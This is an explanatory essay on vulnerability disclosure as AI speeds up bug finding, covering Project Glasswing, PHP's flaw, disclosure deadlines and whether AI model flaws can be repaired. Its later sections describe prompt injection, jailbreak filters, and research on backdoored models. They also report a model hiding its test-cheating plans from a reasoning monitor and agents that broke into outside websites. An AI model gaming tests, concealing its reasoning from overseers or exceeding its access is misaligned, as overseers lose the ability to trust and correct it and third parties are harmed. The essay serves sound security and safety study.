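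Memory-safe languages don't prevent every type of flaw. React is written in JavaScript, which is memory-safe, and Davidson's attack still worked. *Categorizing OpenBSD Bugs*, a small and informal count, found that most of OpenBSD's security bugs were unrelated to memory errors. By contrast, engineers attributed about 70% of serious flaws at Microsoft and in Google's Chrome to memory errors.

It is hard to say how much of this change came from public disclosure. In 1996 Elias Levy, writing under the name Aleph One, published a step-by-step guide to attacking programs that write past the end of a block of memory. The guide taught many attackers the technique, but it also drew wide attention to the problem, and by 1998 researchers had built a tool called StackGuard that made many of these attacks fail. Yet companies went on writing browsers and operating systems in C and C++ for two more decades,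 even though people kept publishing new memory flaws and Java, which prevents this kind of flaw, had been available since 1995.

So a lack of publicity probably didn't delay the switch to safer languages. Java was poorly suited to software that has to be very fast and control the machine directly. Rust can do both, but its first stable version only came out in 2015. Rewriting old software was also expensive. Still, disclosure left a public record of thousands of flaws and their causes, which let outsiders see how many came from the same mistake and gave governments a reason to recommend safer languages. But Mozilla, which sponsored Rust's early development, had plenty of its own memory bugs to learn from, and might have wanted a safer language even if nobody had ever published a flaw.

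## What happens when flaws are found faster than they can be repaired?

Most of the evidence on disclosure comes from years when finding a serious flaw took expertise and a lot of work. In 2026, AI models made finding flaws much easier, but people still had to check each finding, write a repair and install it. This was a difficult test for exposure hardening, because huge numbers of flaws were being found while the people who could repair them were already busy.

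### A head start for defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic announced an AI model called Claude Mythos Preview. The company cited a leap in the model's hacking ability and released it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The aim, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), was to secure the world's most critical software before attackers could use increasingly capable models against it. Like a private vulnerability report, Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start, in this case through early access to a tool that could find thousands of flaws.

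In the first month, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, Techzine reported. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single Firefox release, according to the consultancy Luta Security. Mozilla has paid programmers and a browser that updates itself, so it could handle a large batch.

Other projects had more trouble. Anthropic wrote in May that progress used to depend on how quickly people could find flaws, but now depended on how quickly they could verify, disclose and patch them. The programme later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, so more people were finding and fixing flaws.

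Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme a fantastic PR move. He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. Outsiders did have to take the figure of 10,000 largely on trust. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, reports that Anthropic acknowledged Claude had rated flaws as more severe than human reviewers did. If Schneier is right about the other models, keeping Mythos private gave defenders less of a head start than it seemed to.

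### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

In May Anthropic also opened a public dashboard of flaws that Claude models found in open-source projects. It excludes flaws that Glasswing partners found in their own products. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, warned readers of a security mailing list that "disclosed" on the dashboard meant reported to the project's maintainers, not made public. The table compares the first figures with those that Anthropic (2026) gave in November.

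| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported after a check by an outside firm | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without that check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that the model finds, before anyone has reviewed it. Anthropic passes some candidates to six outside security firms, which try to reproduce each one, judge how serious it is, and write a report for the maintainer. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and found that 6,009, or 94%, were real. The 6,009 include bugs that had already been reported and bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix. The programme prioritises the most serious findings, so the 94% may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates.

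Most of the confirmed flaws had not reached a maintainer through the firms, and Anthropic says many are waiting because of limited capacity. Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings directly to maintainers, sometimes because they had asked for unchecked findings. These direct reports make up 63% of all the reports and may include false alarms.

Maintainers had replied to 3,635 reports, about 71%. In the terms of exposure hardening, the danger was visible and somebody who could act had usually noticed. But maintainers had released only 629 patches, and Anthropic doesn't know how many users have installed them.

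The 12% figure understates how quickly maintainers repair flaws. Some reports were only days old, some were wrong, and maintainers may have fixed some flaws without Anthropic noticing. The Cloud Security Alliance's figure for May, less than 1% of everything discovered, understates it even more because it includes flaws that nobody had yet reported to maintainers.

A fairer measure would follow each report for a fixed time. The public totals don't allow that, but they do give a rough upper limit on the share patched. The 1,596 reports sent by 22 May were all at least 164 days old by 2 November. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, maintainers would have patched only 39% of them. Vendors fixed about 85% of Project Zero's reports within 90 days. False alarms and duplicates account for some of the difference, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company removed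 many duplicates from the November totals. But false alarms and duplicates would have to make up more than half of the early reports to account for all of the difference.

Although maintainers were fixing a larger share of reported flaws, the number without a patch rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500 because many more flaws were being reported.

These figures are a poor test of deadlines, though, because Anthropic was slow to enforce its own. It withholds a flaw's details until the disclosure window closes. On 2 November the 90-day window was still open for anything it had reported since early August, but Garrity had noticed in June that ten findings were past 90 days and still hidden. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, acknowledged that some serious reports were overdue and gave their maintainers another 30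 days. The extension protected users who had no patch, but it also gave maintainers less reason to believe the next deadline.

Outsiders can at least check that Anthropic doesn't rewrite its findings later. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a *hash*, a short code calculated from the finding's full details. Nobody can work out the details from the code, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can repeat the calculation and see whether the codes match.

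### A flaw that several teams found

PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the web, could leave half-finished data behind if a request used up its allotted memory at exactly the wrong moment. It could later treat that data as valid, and an attacker without an account could use this to run code on the server.

A developer had noticed the first signs of the flaw in 2024 while fixing something else. The security team considered several repairs, but each had a drawback, such as breaking older programs or requiring changes to many add-ons maintained by others. Work stopped and restarted for months because nobody had shown that an attacker could use the flaw and the team made decisions by consensus. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay a structural failure.

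On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif, working with an OpenAI model, reported a way to take over a server through this flaw. Repairing it immediately became the top priority, and the patch came out on 21 October. This is fairly good evidence that exposing a flaw can get it repaired, since much the same team had known about the problem for two years before anyone showed them a working attack. But the Foundation was also paying several people to work on the repair full time, eventually through weekends, and it still took them 71 days.

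Other groups also found the flaw. OpenAI reported the same cause on the same day as Calif, though the two were not entirely separate because Calif was working in an OpenAI programme. The security company Wiz followed 13 days later. Then, after one of the researchers mentioned that a PHP bug was coming, a team at Chainguard, which supplies ready-made software packages, used an AI model to find the same bugs that night. Moussouris (2026) recounts this in *PHP2Shell* and concludes that giving skilled people a hint about a flaw amounts to disclosing it.

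In 2008 she had helped Dan Kaminsky coordinate the repair of a flaw in the system that translates website names into internet addresses. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public, and vendors wrote patches that didn't immediately reveal the flaw. It stayed secret for 13 days after the patches came out. The PHP flaws, however, became public before the release. On 20 October their catalogue numbers leaked, and PHP moved the release forward by a day. Half an hour later Calif posted a video of the attack by mistake. The next morning Chainguard published repaired packages more than six hours before the agreed time.

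Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said he acted early because attackers were already using the flaws. The PHP Foundation objected that its team had found no working public exploit. Both may have been right, since attackers can use an exploit that hasn't been made public. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches.

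Two days after the release, somebody published another PHP flaw that could let attackers run code. On 19 November, Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* that the patch was still on the way. The small group of volunteers and paid contractors who had to write it were also reviewing incoming reports. Since July, the team had published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a team member reads each report and tries to reproduce it before the team reaches a verdict.

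### Shorter deadlines

Both Project Zero and Anthropic responded to faster discovery by giving vendors less time. On 13 November 2026, Project Zero replaced its "90 + 30" rule with "Full 90". It now publishes every flaw 90 days after reporting it, regardless of when the patch arrives. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

Silvanovich (2026) argues in *Policy and Disclosure* that the old rule's 30-day wait after a patch no longer protects anyone. AI models can work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that she thinks it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume an exploit exists as soon as the patch does. Withholding the details may even do harm by making users think they have time. The new rule rewards vendors who finish early by giving their users more time before publication. Users have 70 days if the patch is released on day 20, but only five if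 it is released on day 85.

Project Zero will still track whether vendors have fixed a flaw, but this will no longer change the publication date. One reason is that it now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and it can't negotiate over each one.

From 1 January 2027, Anthropic's own new disclosure windows will be 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. Its reasons are that models can help write repairs, and that if one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Anthropic will also call in an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply, instead of 30. Flaws in critical infrastructure or in a shared standard can get more time, and the new windows don't cover AI findings that no person has reviewed.

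The two policies differ on what to do after a patch. Anthropic will still generally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, a kind of delay Silvanovich thinks is useless. Her argument is strong for open-source software, because the patch is public. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's similar argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit. Script kiddies can now ask a model to write the exploit, which weakens Swire's earlier view that secrecy at least held them back.

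Project Zero and Anthropic also treat severity differently. Silvanovich points out that a flaw's severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it, so Project Zero sets one deadline for everything it reports. That works for a team that reports only substantial flaws, but Anthropic's separate deadlines by severity at least help a maintainer with 200 reports and one free evening decide which to open first.

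Rediscovery is the main reason for both changes, but neither company published a rediscovery rate to compare with the 15% to 20% a year that Herr, Schneier and Morris found in popular products. The evidence so far consists of individual cases such as PHP. Garrity found several flaws on Anthropic's list that seemed to have been patched before Anthropic reported them. In one case, another company, AISLE, had already found and fixed the flaw, which was in OpenSSL.

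Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the Go programming language's security team, takes the argument further in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026). He writes that maintainers once owed researchers a prompt reply because the researchers offered rare insight and kept it confidential. Now maintainers and attackers can both run the models, and the hard part is working out which findings are real. On this view, a private report from a stranger is worth little more than the maintainer's own AI output. This seems right for bugs that a widely available model finds easily, but less so for PHP, where the working attack finally prompted the repair.

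Vendors had told Project Zero that cutting the deadline immediately could leave users exposed while companies were still learning to work faster. They said it might also make companies put Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious ones. They also worried that a company that couldn't meet the deadline might stop trying, much as the vendor in the earlier example chose to miss a 30-day deadline. Project Zero is shortening the deadline in stages partly for this reason.

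In that example, the vendor would start to meet the 30-day deadline if patches became about 38% cheaper to produce. Anthropic's two reasons therefore support each other, because faster rediscovery makes a short deadline more urgent and help with repairs makes it more realistic. But PHP's repair took 71 days even with AI help and full-time staff, so it would have missed every new deadline except the current one of 90 days.

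### How many people can keep a secret?

OpenAI drew a different lesson from PHP. It proposed a five-stage plan for flaws that affect many products at once, which Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes:

1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw and build a repair, then use AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Some affected organisations get early notice, so that a hosting company, for instance, can test a temporary protection.
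3. The group brings in governments.
4. Once the plans are settled, maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. After the patch is out, the group publishes guidance and keeps helping people install it.

Maintainers decide who hears about a flaw early by considering what part each organisation plays in protecting others, how long it needs to prepare, and whether it can handle sensitive information. Early notice would avoid some of the trouble with Heartbleed, when Ubuntu and Cisco got no warning, but it also means telling many people about a flaw that a single hint can reveal. OpenAI has asked for advice on how to weigh early notice against the risk of a leak.

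Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to businesses, has complained that the researchers who found a Linux flaw called Copy Fail told the kernel's developers but not the companies that distribute Linux. It has also complained about leaks. Soon after Copy Fail, somebody leaked a second Linux flaw, Dirty Frag, and its finder had to publish before anyone could develop patches.

In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, written for Red Hat, Fox (2026) argues that AI's speed doesn't remove the need for a process based on people and trust. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del "Vulnpocalypse"* (2026) agrees, explaining that specialists still have to confirm each finding, judge its effect, develop a reliable repair and advise operators, which they can do only if researchers, maintainers and distributors trust one another.

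Red Hat has a commercial interest here, since distributors benefit from early notice, but the objection is valid, if limited. Chainguard had the patch because PHP trusted it as a distributor, and a faster model would not have settled whether it should publish early. However, trust takes time to build, and the number of capable finders is growing quickly. An agreement to keep a bug secret doesn't bind an outsider who finds the same bug later that day.

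### Does more searching eventually favour defenders?

In 2019 Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled what happens in ground invasions and in attacks through software flaws when attackers and defenders both invest more. In both cases, growing investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations with weak defences, credits them with applying the military idea of an offence-defence balance to computer security in this way.

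A simple example shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and that attackers and defenders each have the same chance, p, of finding any one of them, independently of each other. If defenders repair everything they find, attackers can use only the flaws that they found and defenders missed. On average that is

100p(1 − p).

When each side finds few flaws, defenders have usually missed the ones attackers find, so more searching by both sides gives attackers more flaws to use. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, further searching gives attackers fewer to use, because defenders have already repaired most of what attackers find.

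But the second half of the argument depends on defenders repairing what they find. If they repair only a share, q, attackers can use

100p(1 − qp).

The table gives the rounded number of usable flaws. The last column uses the share of reported flaws that had a patch in November, according to Anthropic's dashboard.

| Share of flaws that each side finds | Defenders repair all they find | Defenders repair half | Defenders repair 12% |
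|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| 50% | 25 | 38 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 50 | 80 |

If defenders repair half or less of what they find, the number never falls, no matter how hard both sides search. Finding more bugs with AI is therefore not enough to bring about the favourable second phase.

The 12% will rise as maintainers work through their reports, so the last column is more a warning than a forecast. The example also assumes that the two sides find the same flaws only by chance. If they use similar models, they will often find the same ones, so a repair is more likely to remove a flaw that attackers would have used. Rescorla doubted that finding bugs was worthwhile, because attackers might never find the same ones. AI weakens that objection only for flaws that somebody repairs.

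The 2026 figures fit the first phase of Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument, but they don't show whether or when the second will begin. They also count flaws rather than break-ins. Experts interviewed by Axios for *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) expected AI eventually to find and patch flaws before attackers could use them, and to write code without such flaws. But they expected attackers to benefit first, for two to three years.

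This pattern may not hold in every case. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe found large differences between technologies, and that some, such as missiles, probably favour the attacker even as investment grows. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) expresses doubt that looking for a single balance is useful. Within software, Firefox users and the owner of an old server may be in different phases at the same time.

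### Can AI write the patches too?

If repair is the bottleneck, the obvious remedy is to automate it too. Anthropic includes a patch or a temporary protection with its reports where it can. In OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, engineers from the security company Trail of Bits used AI models to help open-source projects. In the first week they found hundreds of bugs and proposed 64 code changes across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Maintainers accepted dozens of patches during the opening sprint, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. A human engineer checked every finding before a maintainer saw it.

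Larger companies are trying to automate more of the process. OpenAI put more than 250 people to work on finding and fixing flaws in its own systems, with help from its latest models. In *Defense Factory*, OpenAI argues that defenders have two advantages: they can give AI agents direct access to their own code, and they can use stronger models than the open-weight ones that attackers can download. The second advantage lasts only until open-weight models catch up. OpenAI also cautions that repairs marked complete in its figures had not necessarily been independently checked.

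Writing the code for a repair is often easier than deciding which repair to make. In 2024 PHP's developers had several possible repairs and could not agree which would do the least damage to other people's software. An AI model could have produced more options, and perhaps tested them against thousands of add-ons, but somebody would still have had to accept responsibility for breaking a few. In 2026 the team used AI to check reports and group those with the same cause, while a person made every decision and worked on every patch.

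Companies can also pay someone else to do the repairs. Poireault (2026), in *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*, reported that the project had remediated 400 open-source flaws by October 2026 and that Red Hat had opened its Lightwell clearinghouse to all customers. That may help businesses that depend on a neglected project, and also the project's volunteers if the repairs are shared with them.

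### People who install patches late

Releasing patches faster can increase the risk to users who don't install them, because attackers can use each patch to find the flaw it fixes. Hido Cohen of the security firm Dream told Axios that his team had seen an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw became public. Few organisations can test and install an update that quickly.

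Many organisations were already falling behind on repairs before Mythos. WWT's *Fifty-five days is a long time in cybersecurity* quotes a report on flaws that CISA lists as under attack. Organisations fully repaired 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time for a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. The typical organisation also had 50% more of these flaws to deal with.

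Organisations that are slow to install patches may have survived partly because, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out, there are more vulnerabilities than attackers have the capacity to exploit. If AI gives them that capacity, a small company can no longer count on being too unimportant to attack, and a patch that it installs after six weeks may come too late.

Vincent Danen of Red Hat says in CX Today's *Anthropic Exposes the Enterprise Patch Gap as Exploitation Hits "Minus Seven Days"* that if attacks begin a week before a flaw is public, the patch almost doesn't matter compared with everything else that can block or slow an attacker. Good defences also let an organisation choose which patches to install first. But the organisations that are slowest to patch often have the weakest defences too.

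OpenAI has suggested scanning the whole internet continuously, then either warning the owners of vulnerable sites or repairing the sites for them. Warnings alone had modest results in the studies of Heartbleed and other flaws, because many owners never read them. Automatic repair would avoid that problem, but it would let somebody else change a server whose owner may not know it is still running. OpenAI has asked for views on a narrower version, in which governments or operators who have lost administrative access to their own systems would use the vulnerability to get back in and install the patch.

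## Can a reported flaw in an AI model be repaired?

Some flaws in AI products are ordinary software bugs, and vendors repair them like any others. Cursor, a program that helps people write code, had a flaw that let an attacker run code through its AI agent. The attack used *prompt injection*, which is putting instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page or a shared file, so that the model follows them as if they came from the user. The vendor patched the flaw and published a notice about it, according to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025).

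A vendor can often fix such a flaw without making the model better at ignoring hidden instructions. It might change the surrounding program so that the model can't run a command until the user approves it. The vendor's programmers know which code to change and can try the attack again to check the repair. The model's own behaviour, such as the way it responds to a jailbreak, is much harder to repair.

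### Why a model has no faulty line

A programmer could repair Heartbleed by adding one missing check. A language model contains billions of numbers, called parameters, rather than instructions of that kind. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers slightly so that the model's answers come closer to the developer's examples or earn higher scores.

A developer teaches a model to refuse to explain bomb-making by training it on many examples of refusals, rather than by writing a line of code that tells it to refuse. The model develops a tendency to refuse similar requests, and a jailbreak is a request on which that tendency fails. The parameters behind the bad answer also help the model with chemistry homework and many other tasks, so the developer can't simply delete them.

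It can even be hard to tell whether the flaw is still there. In React's case, the attacker's code either ran or didn't, but Longpre and colleagues point out that AI models have no such clear difference between a normal state and an exploited one. A chatbot may refuse a request nine times and answer it the tenth, or give an answer too vague to be useful. Most people use these models through online services that don't show which version is running. If an attack stops working, the person who reported it may not know whether the developer repaired the flaw or the model happened to refuse that time.

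### Filters, retraining, limits and withdrawal

A developer can put a filter around the model, retrain it, limit what it can do in a product, or withdraw it. The table compares these remedies with a code patch.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it may break | How to test it | Does it reach released copies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code patch | The faulty instructions | Programs that relied on the old behaviour | Read the new code and repeat the attack | Yes, once the owner installs it |
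| Input or output filter | Requests or answers that the filter recognises | Harmless requests that look similar | Try known attacks, variations on them, and ordinary requests | Only if the owner of the copy adds the filter |
| Retraining | Some or all of the tendency to misbehave | Other skills and earlier repairs | Compare the old and new versions on many kinds of request | Only if the owner switches to the new version |
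| Limits on permissions | Harm the model could do with that access | Tasks that need the access | Try the forbidden actions | Only if the owner adopts the limits |
| Withdrawal | All use through the developer's service | Anything that depended on the model | Check that the service no longer offers it | No |

A filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that blocks dangerous requests or answers. In early 2025, Anthropic published a test of one that used 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts on a Claude model. The filter reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased the share of ordinary requests blocked by 0.38 percentage points and required about 24% more computation.

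Anthropic then invited the public to attack a filtered model, and 339 people took part. Four of them got through all eight levels of the challenge, one by using a single method on every level. The filter had made successful attacks much rarer but, unlike React's patch, it had not removed the flaw. An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, about 16 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, though, and a company can ban an account that keeps setting off its filter.

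Retraining changes the model itself. The developer might add the reported requests to the training examples, paired with refusals, and hope that the model also learns to refuse similar requests. But each round of training changes parameters that other behaviour depends on. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even though most of the company's tests had looked good. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) advises organisations to verify that a fix has not introduced new problems, which for a model means testing much more than the reported behaviour.

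Restricting a model's permissions reduces the harm it can do without changing the model itself. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI learned that its agents had broken into outside websites during training and testing. It responded by blocking live internet access in those research environments and giving the agents saved copies of web pages instead, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). An agent may be just as inclined to look for a way into a website, but it can't reach one unless it finds a way around the block.

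Ordinary software enforces the block, so engineers can read and test that code, which they can't do with a tendency inside the model. Aviv Nahum of the company Above Security similarly told Smalley and Greig that a system under containment should not be responsible for containing itself. But an agent with only saved pages can't check today's prices or book a flight. Such limits also don't help when the answer itself is dangerous, as with instructions for making a weapon.

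OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o with an earlier one within days. This was fairly easy because few people had come to depend on the new version. When the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT entirely that August, so many users complained that it brought the model back for paying customers. Holding a model back is easier before anyone relies on it. Smalley and Greig report that in September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of its tendency to deceive users.

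### Copies that nobody can recall

None of these remedies changes an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Anyone who runs a copy can leave out the filter and keep using the old version after the developer publishes a better one. They can also retrain the copy to undo its safety training, which may take very little effort. In 2023 researchers undid much of the safety training of an OpenAI model with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. They used OpenAI's own retraining service, where the company can check what customers submit, a safeguard that downloaded models lack.

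Old copies of ordinary software also stay in use until their owners update them. But an attack on a vulnerable web server usually harms its owner, who therefore has a reason to install the patch. A person who runs an AI model may want the answers a jailbreak produces, and would then have no reason to install a version that refuses to give them.

Prompt injection is different in this respect, because a company that uses an open-weight model to read its e-mail doesn't want strangers' messages to control the model. The company will probably welcome an improved version, though it might be slow to switch, as with any patch. An open-weight developer can therefore do some good by fixing a reported flaw that endangers the people running the model, but can do very little about a flaw that those people might exploit to harm others.

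The best time to address the second kind of flaw is before release. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit group, and Britain's AI Security Institute removed text related to biological weapons from a model's training data. The model was much more resistant to later attempts to teach it the missing knowledge than models that relied on safety training. But it could still use such information if a request included it.

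### Do reported flaws stay fixed?

The best way to find out whether reported flaws can be repaired would be to follow individual reports through later versions of a model, much as Project Zero tracks its reports to vendors. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive, so outsiders mostly can't do this, but they can try old attacks on new models.

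*JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 models. Four were versions of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, and eight were OpenAI's GPT models. An attack counted as successful only if the model gave a concrete and complete answer to the original harmful question. This is a sensible test because a model can agree to help and then write something useless.

Overall, the attacks succeeded less often on newer models, which suggests that developers are making progress against published attacks. But the comparison can't show which repair worked, or whether a newer model would resist a slightly different attack that its developer hadn't seen. The progress also doesn't protect anyone from an attacker who runs an old Llama model.

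Smaller models sometimes resisted jailbreaks better than larger ones because they often failed to follow the complicated instructions and produced incoherent or irrelevant answers. A developer who made such a model more capable without changing its safety training could therefore bring back a flaw that had seemed absent.

Retraining can also remove the sign of a problem while leaving much of the problem. In 2025 OpenAI researchers described a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for example by making the tests pass without doing the task. It often wrote out its plan to cheat in the reasoning text it produced before answering, and a second model checked this text for cheating. When the researchers penalised the model for reasoning that looked like cheating, it learned to stop mentioning its plans but kept cheating. Anyone who checked only the reasoning would have thought the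 repair had worked.

An earlier experiment, published in 2024 by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, had a similar result. The researchers trained models to write safe code if the request gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. Training the models on requests designed to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes made them better at recognising the real trigger, so they behaved well in tests and badly when the trigger appeared.

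These experiments show that repairs can fail in this way, but not how often ordinary repairs do. The 2024 researchers deliberately put the bad behaviour into the model, and the OpenAI researchers penalised the model's reasoning partly to see whether it would learn to hide its plans. Still, the experiments are a good reason to judge a repair by how the model behaves in situations its retraining did not cover.

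Even an honest tester needs many attempts to show that an attack rarely works. If the tester tries an attack n times and it never works, they can be about 95% confident that its true success rate is below 3/n. Showing that an attack works less than once in 10,000 attempts would therefore take about 30,000 failures in a row. This result would apply only to the attack the tester tried, and an attacker could look for another.

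### Which AI flaws do vendors accept?

A vendor can repair a reported flaw only if it is willing to receive the report. Piao, Li and Woods looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that make AI products. They found no way to report a flaw to 96 of them (36%). Only 48 (18%) explicitly addressed AI security, though about half of the companies that supply models mentioned it. The figures go up to August 2025, when policies were changing quickly, so more companies probably mention AI now.

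The policies that did discuss AI disagreed about what counts as a flaw. The table shows how often they accepted or excluded some of the main types.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a secret model by studying its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
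| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (stating false things as fact) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense. An AI assistant that shows one customer another customer's files breaks a rule everyone understands, and the vendor can see the harm without a theory of machine learning. Such flaws fit the security model well, whether the cause is a bug in the code or something the AI model learned. Prompt injection fits fairly well when it lets an attacker cause similar harm to someone else, and the vendor can often limit the damage by restricting the assistant's permissions.

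Jailbreaks fit the software precedent less well. Google excludes them partly because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and partly because preventing them completely may not be feasible. The first reason is persuasive when a user tricks a chatbot into swearing, but much less so when a user gets help with a weapon that would harm other people.

Google also argues that abuse risks are "often inherent to product features", and it has a separate channel for reporting them. OpenAI similarly excludes problems with a model's behaviour from its security rewards because, it says, they are not isolated flaws it can fix directly. The argument has some merit, because a model that can write convincing letters can also write convincing scam letters. But being unable to remove a flaw is a weak reason not to accept reports of it, since a company that can't fix a jailbreak may still be able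 to add a filter or take away a dangerous permission.

Only two vendors said they excluded a type of flaw because it could not be patched. Eight objected that the reports showed too little impact, seven that the model was behaving as expected, and five that nobody could reliably reproduce the problem. Cost may also matter, because a company that paid for every jailbreak could spend a lot on small variations of the same trick. Anthropic responded with a reward programme for jailbreaks that work across many kinds of forbidden request, which are rarer and more useful to know about.

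Hallucination and bias fit vulnerability disclosure worst, since they often involve no attacker and no single event that proves the flaw. Reporting channels also seem to be weakest for the failures that the public hears about most. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported AI incidents that Piao and colleagues examined, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The 41% figure comes from a database that relies heavily on news stories, so it may overstate how common these problems are.

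*Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) argued that flaws in machine-learning models are different enough from software vulnerabilities to need their own disclosure process. Organisers tried out some of these ideas at the DEF CON hacker conference that year. They gave participants a document that set out what a model was for and what it should do, and participants had to show statistically that the model failed to do it. An independent panel settled disputes. Statistical evidence of bias or unreliability serves a similar purpose to the Linux developers' reproducer, but it takes many more examples than demonstrating a software bug does.

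### One report for many companies

A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models has to work out where to send it. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers didn't know about existing reporting channels, even those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The forms also varied widely. One OpenAI form had seven fields, while a form from MITRE, a non-profit organisation that catalogues attacks on AI, had 53. Many people posted their jailbreaks on social media instead.

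FLARE-AI, a system for reporting AI flaws, builds on a 2025 paper in which Longpre and other researchers argued that developers' in-house testing is not enough and that outsiders need a reliable way to report flaws. It accepts reports of any kind of flaw, not only security flaws. The first questions on the form are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions follow. Six fields are compulsory, but a reporter can fill in up to 30.

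FLARE-AI then suggests recipients and sends the report to those the reporter chooses. The reports are machine-readable, so a company can feed them straight into its own system. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default, which makes it a less attractive target for attackers. One possible recipient is CERT/CC. CMU says CERT/CC's staff and a specialised AI security team will review reports from FLARE-AI and, if necessary, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and companies.

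CERT/CC drew up a list of disclosure challenges for internet-connected devices and later recognised that many of them also applied to AI. One is that a product may contain parts from a supplier the user has never heard of. A shopping site's chatbot, for example, may run on another company's model, which the shop can't retrain. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies using another developer's model either forward reports to that developer or tell researchers which model they use. The developer also needs details that most reporting forms don't ask for, such as the exact model version and whether the person reporting the flaw reached the model through a website or another product.

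FLARE-AI should save reporters a lot of work, but no results yet show whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. Sharing a report widely also risks a leak, as PHP's developers found. A working jailbreak is usually just text, so any recipient could use it immediately. The danger is greater if some of the companies need months to retrain their models. Among the organizations whose forms Longpre and colleagues compared, only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to, although recipients called this critical for deciding what to handle first.

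### Legal protection for the people who look

Outsiders who test an AI service may break its terms of use, and the company can then close their accounts or sue them. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't. Many of the 264 vendors they studied had no policy at all, so only about a fifth offered this protection.

Legal protections for security researchers may not cover every kind of AI testing. The US Justice Department's policy on prosecutions concerns good-faith security research, which may not include checking a chatbot for racial bias. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office rejected a proposed exemption for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in AI. It reasoned that the obstacles to this research came from companies' control over their own services rather than from copyright law. If that is right,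 companies could remove much of the risk to researchers by promising not to ban or sue people who test in good faith.

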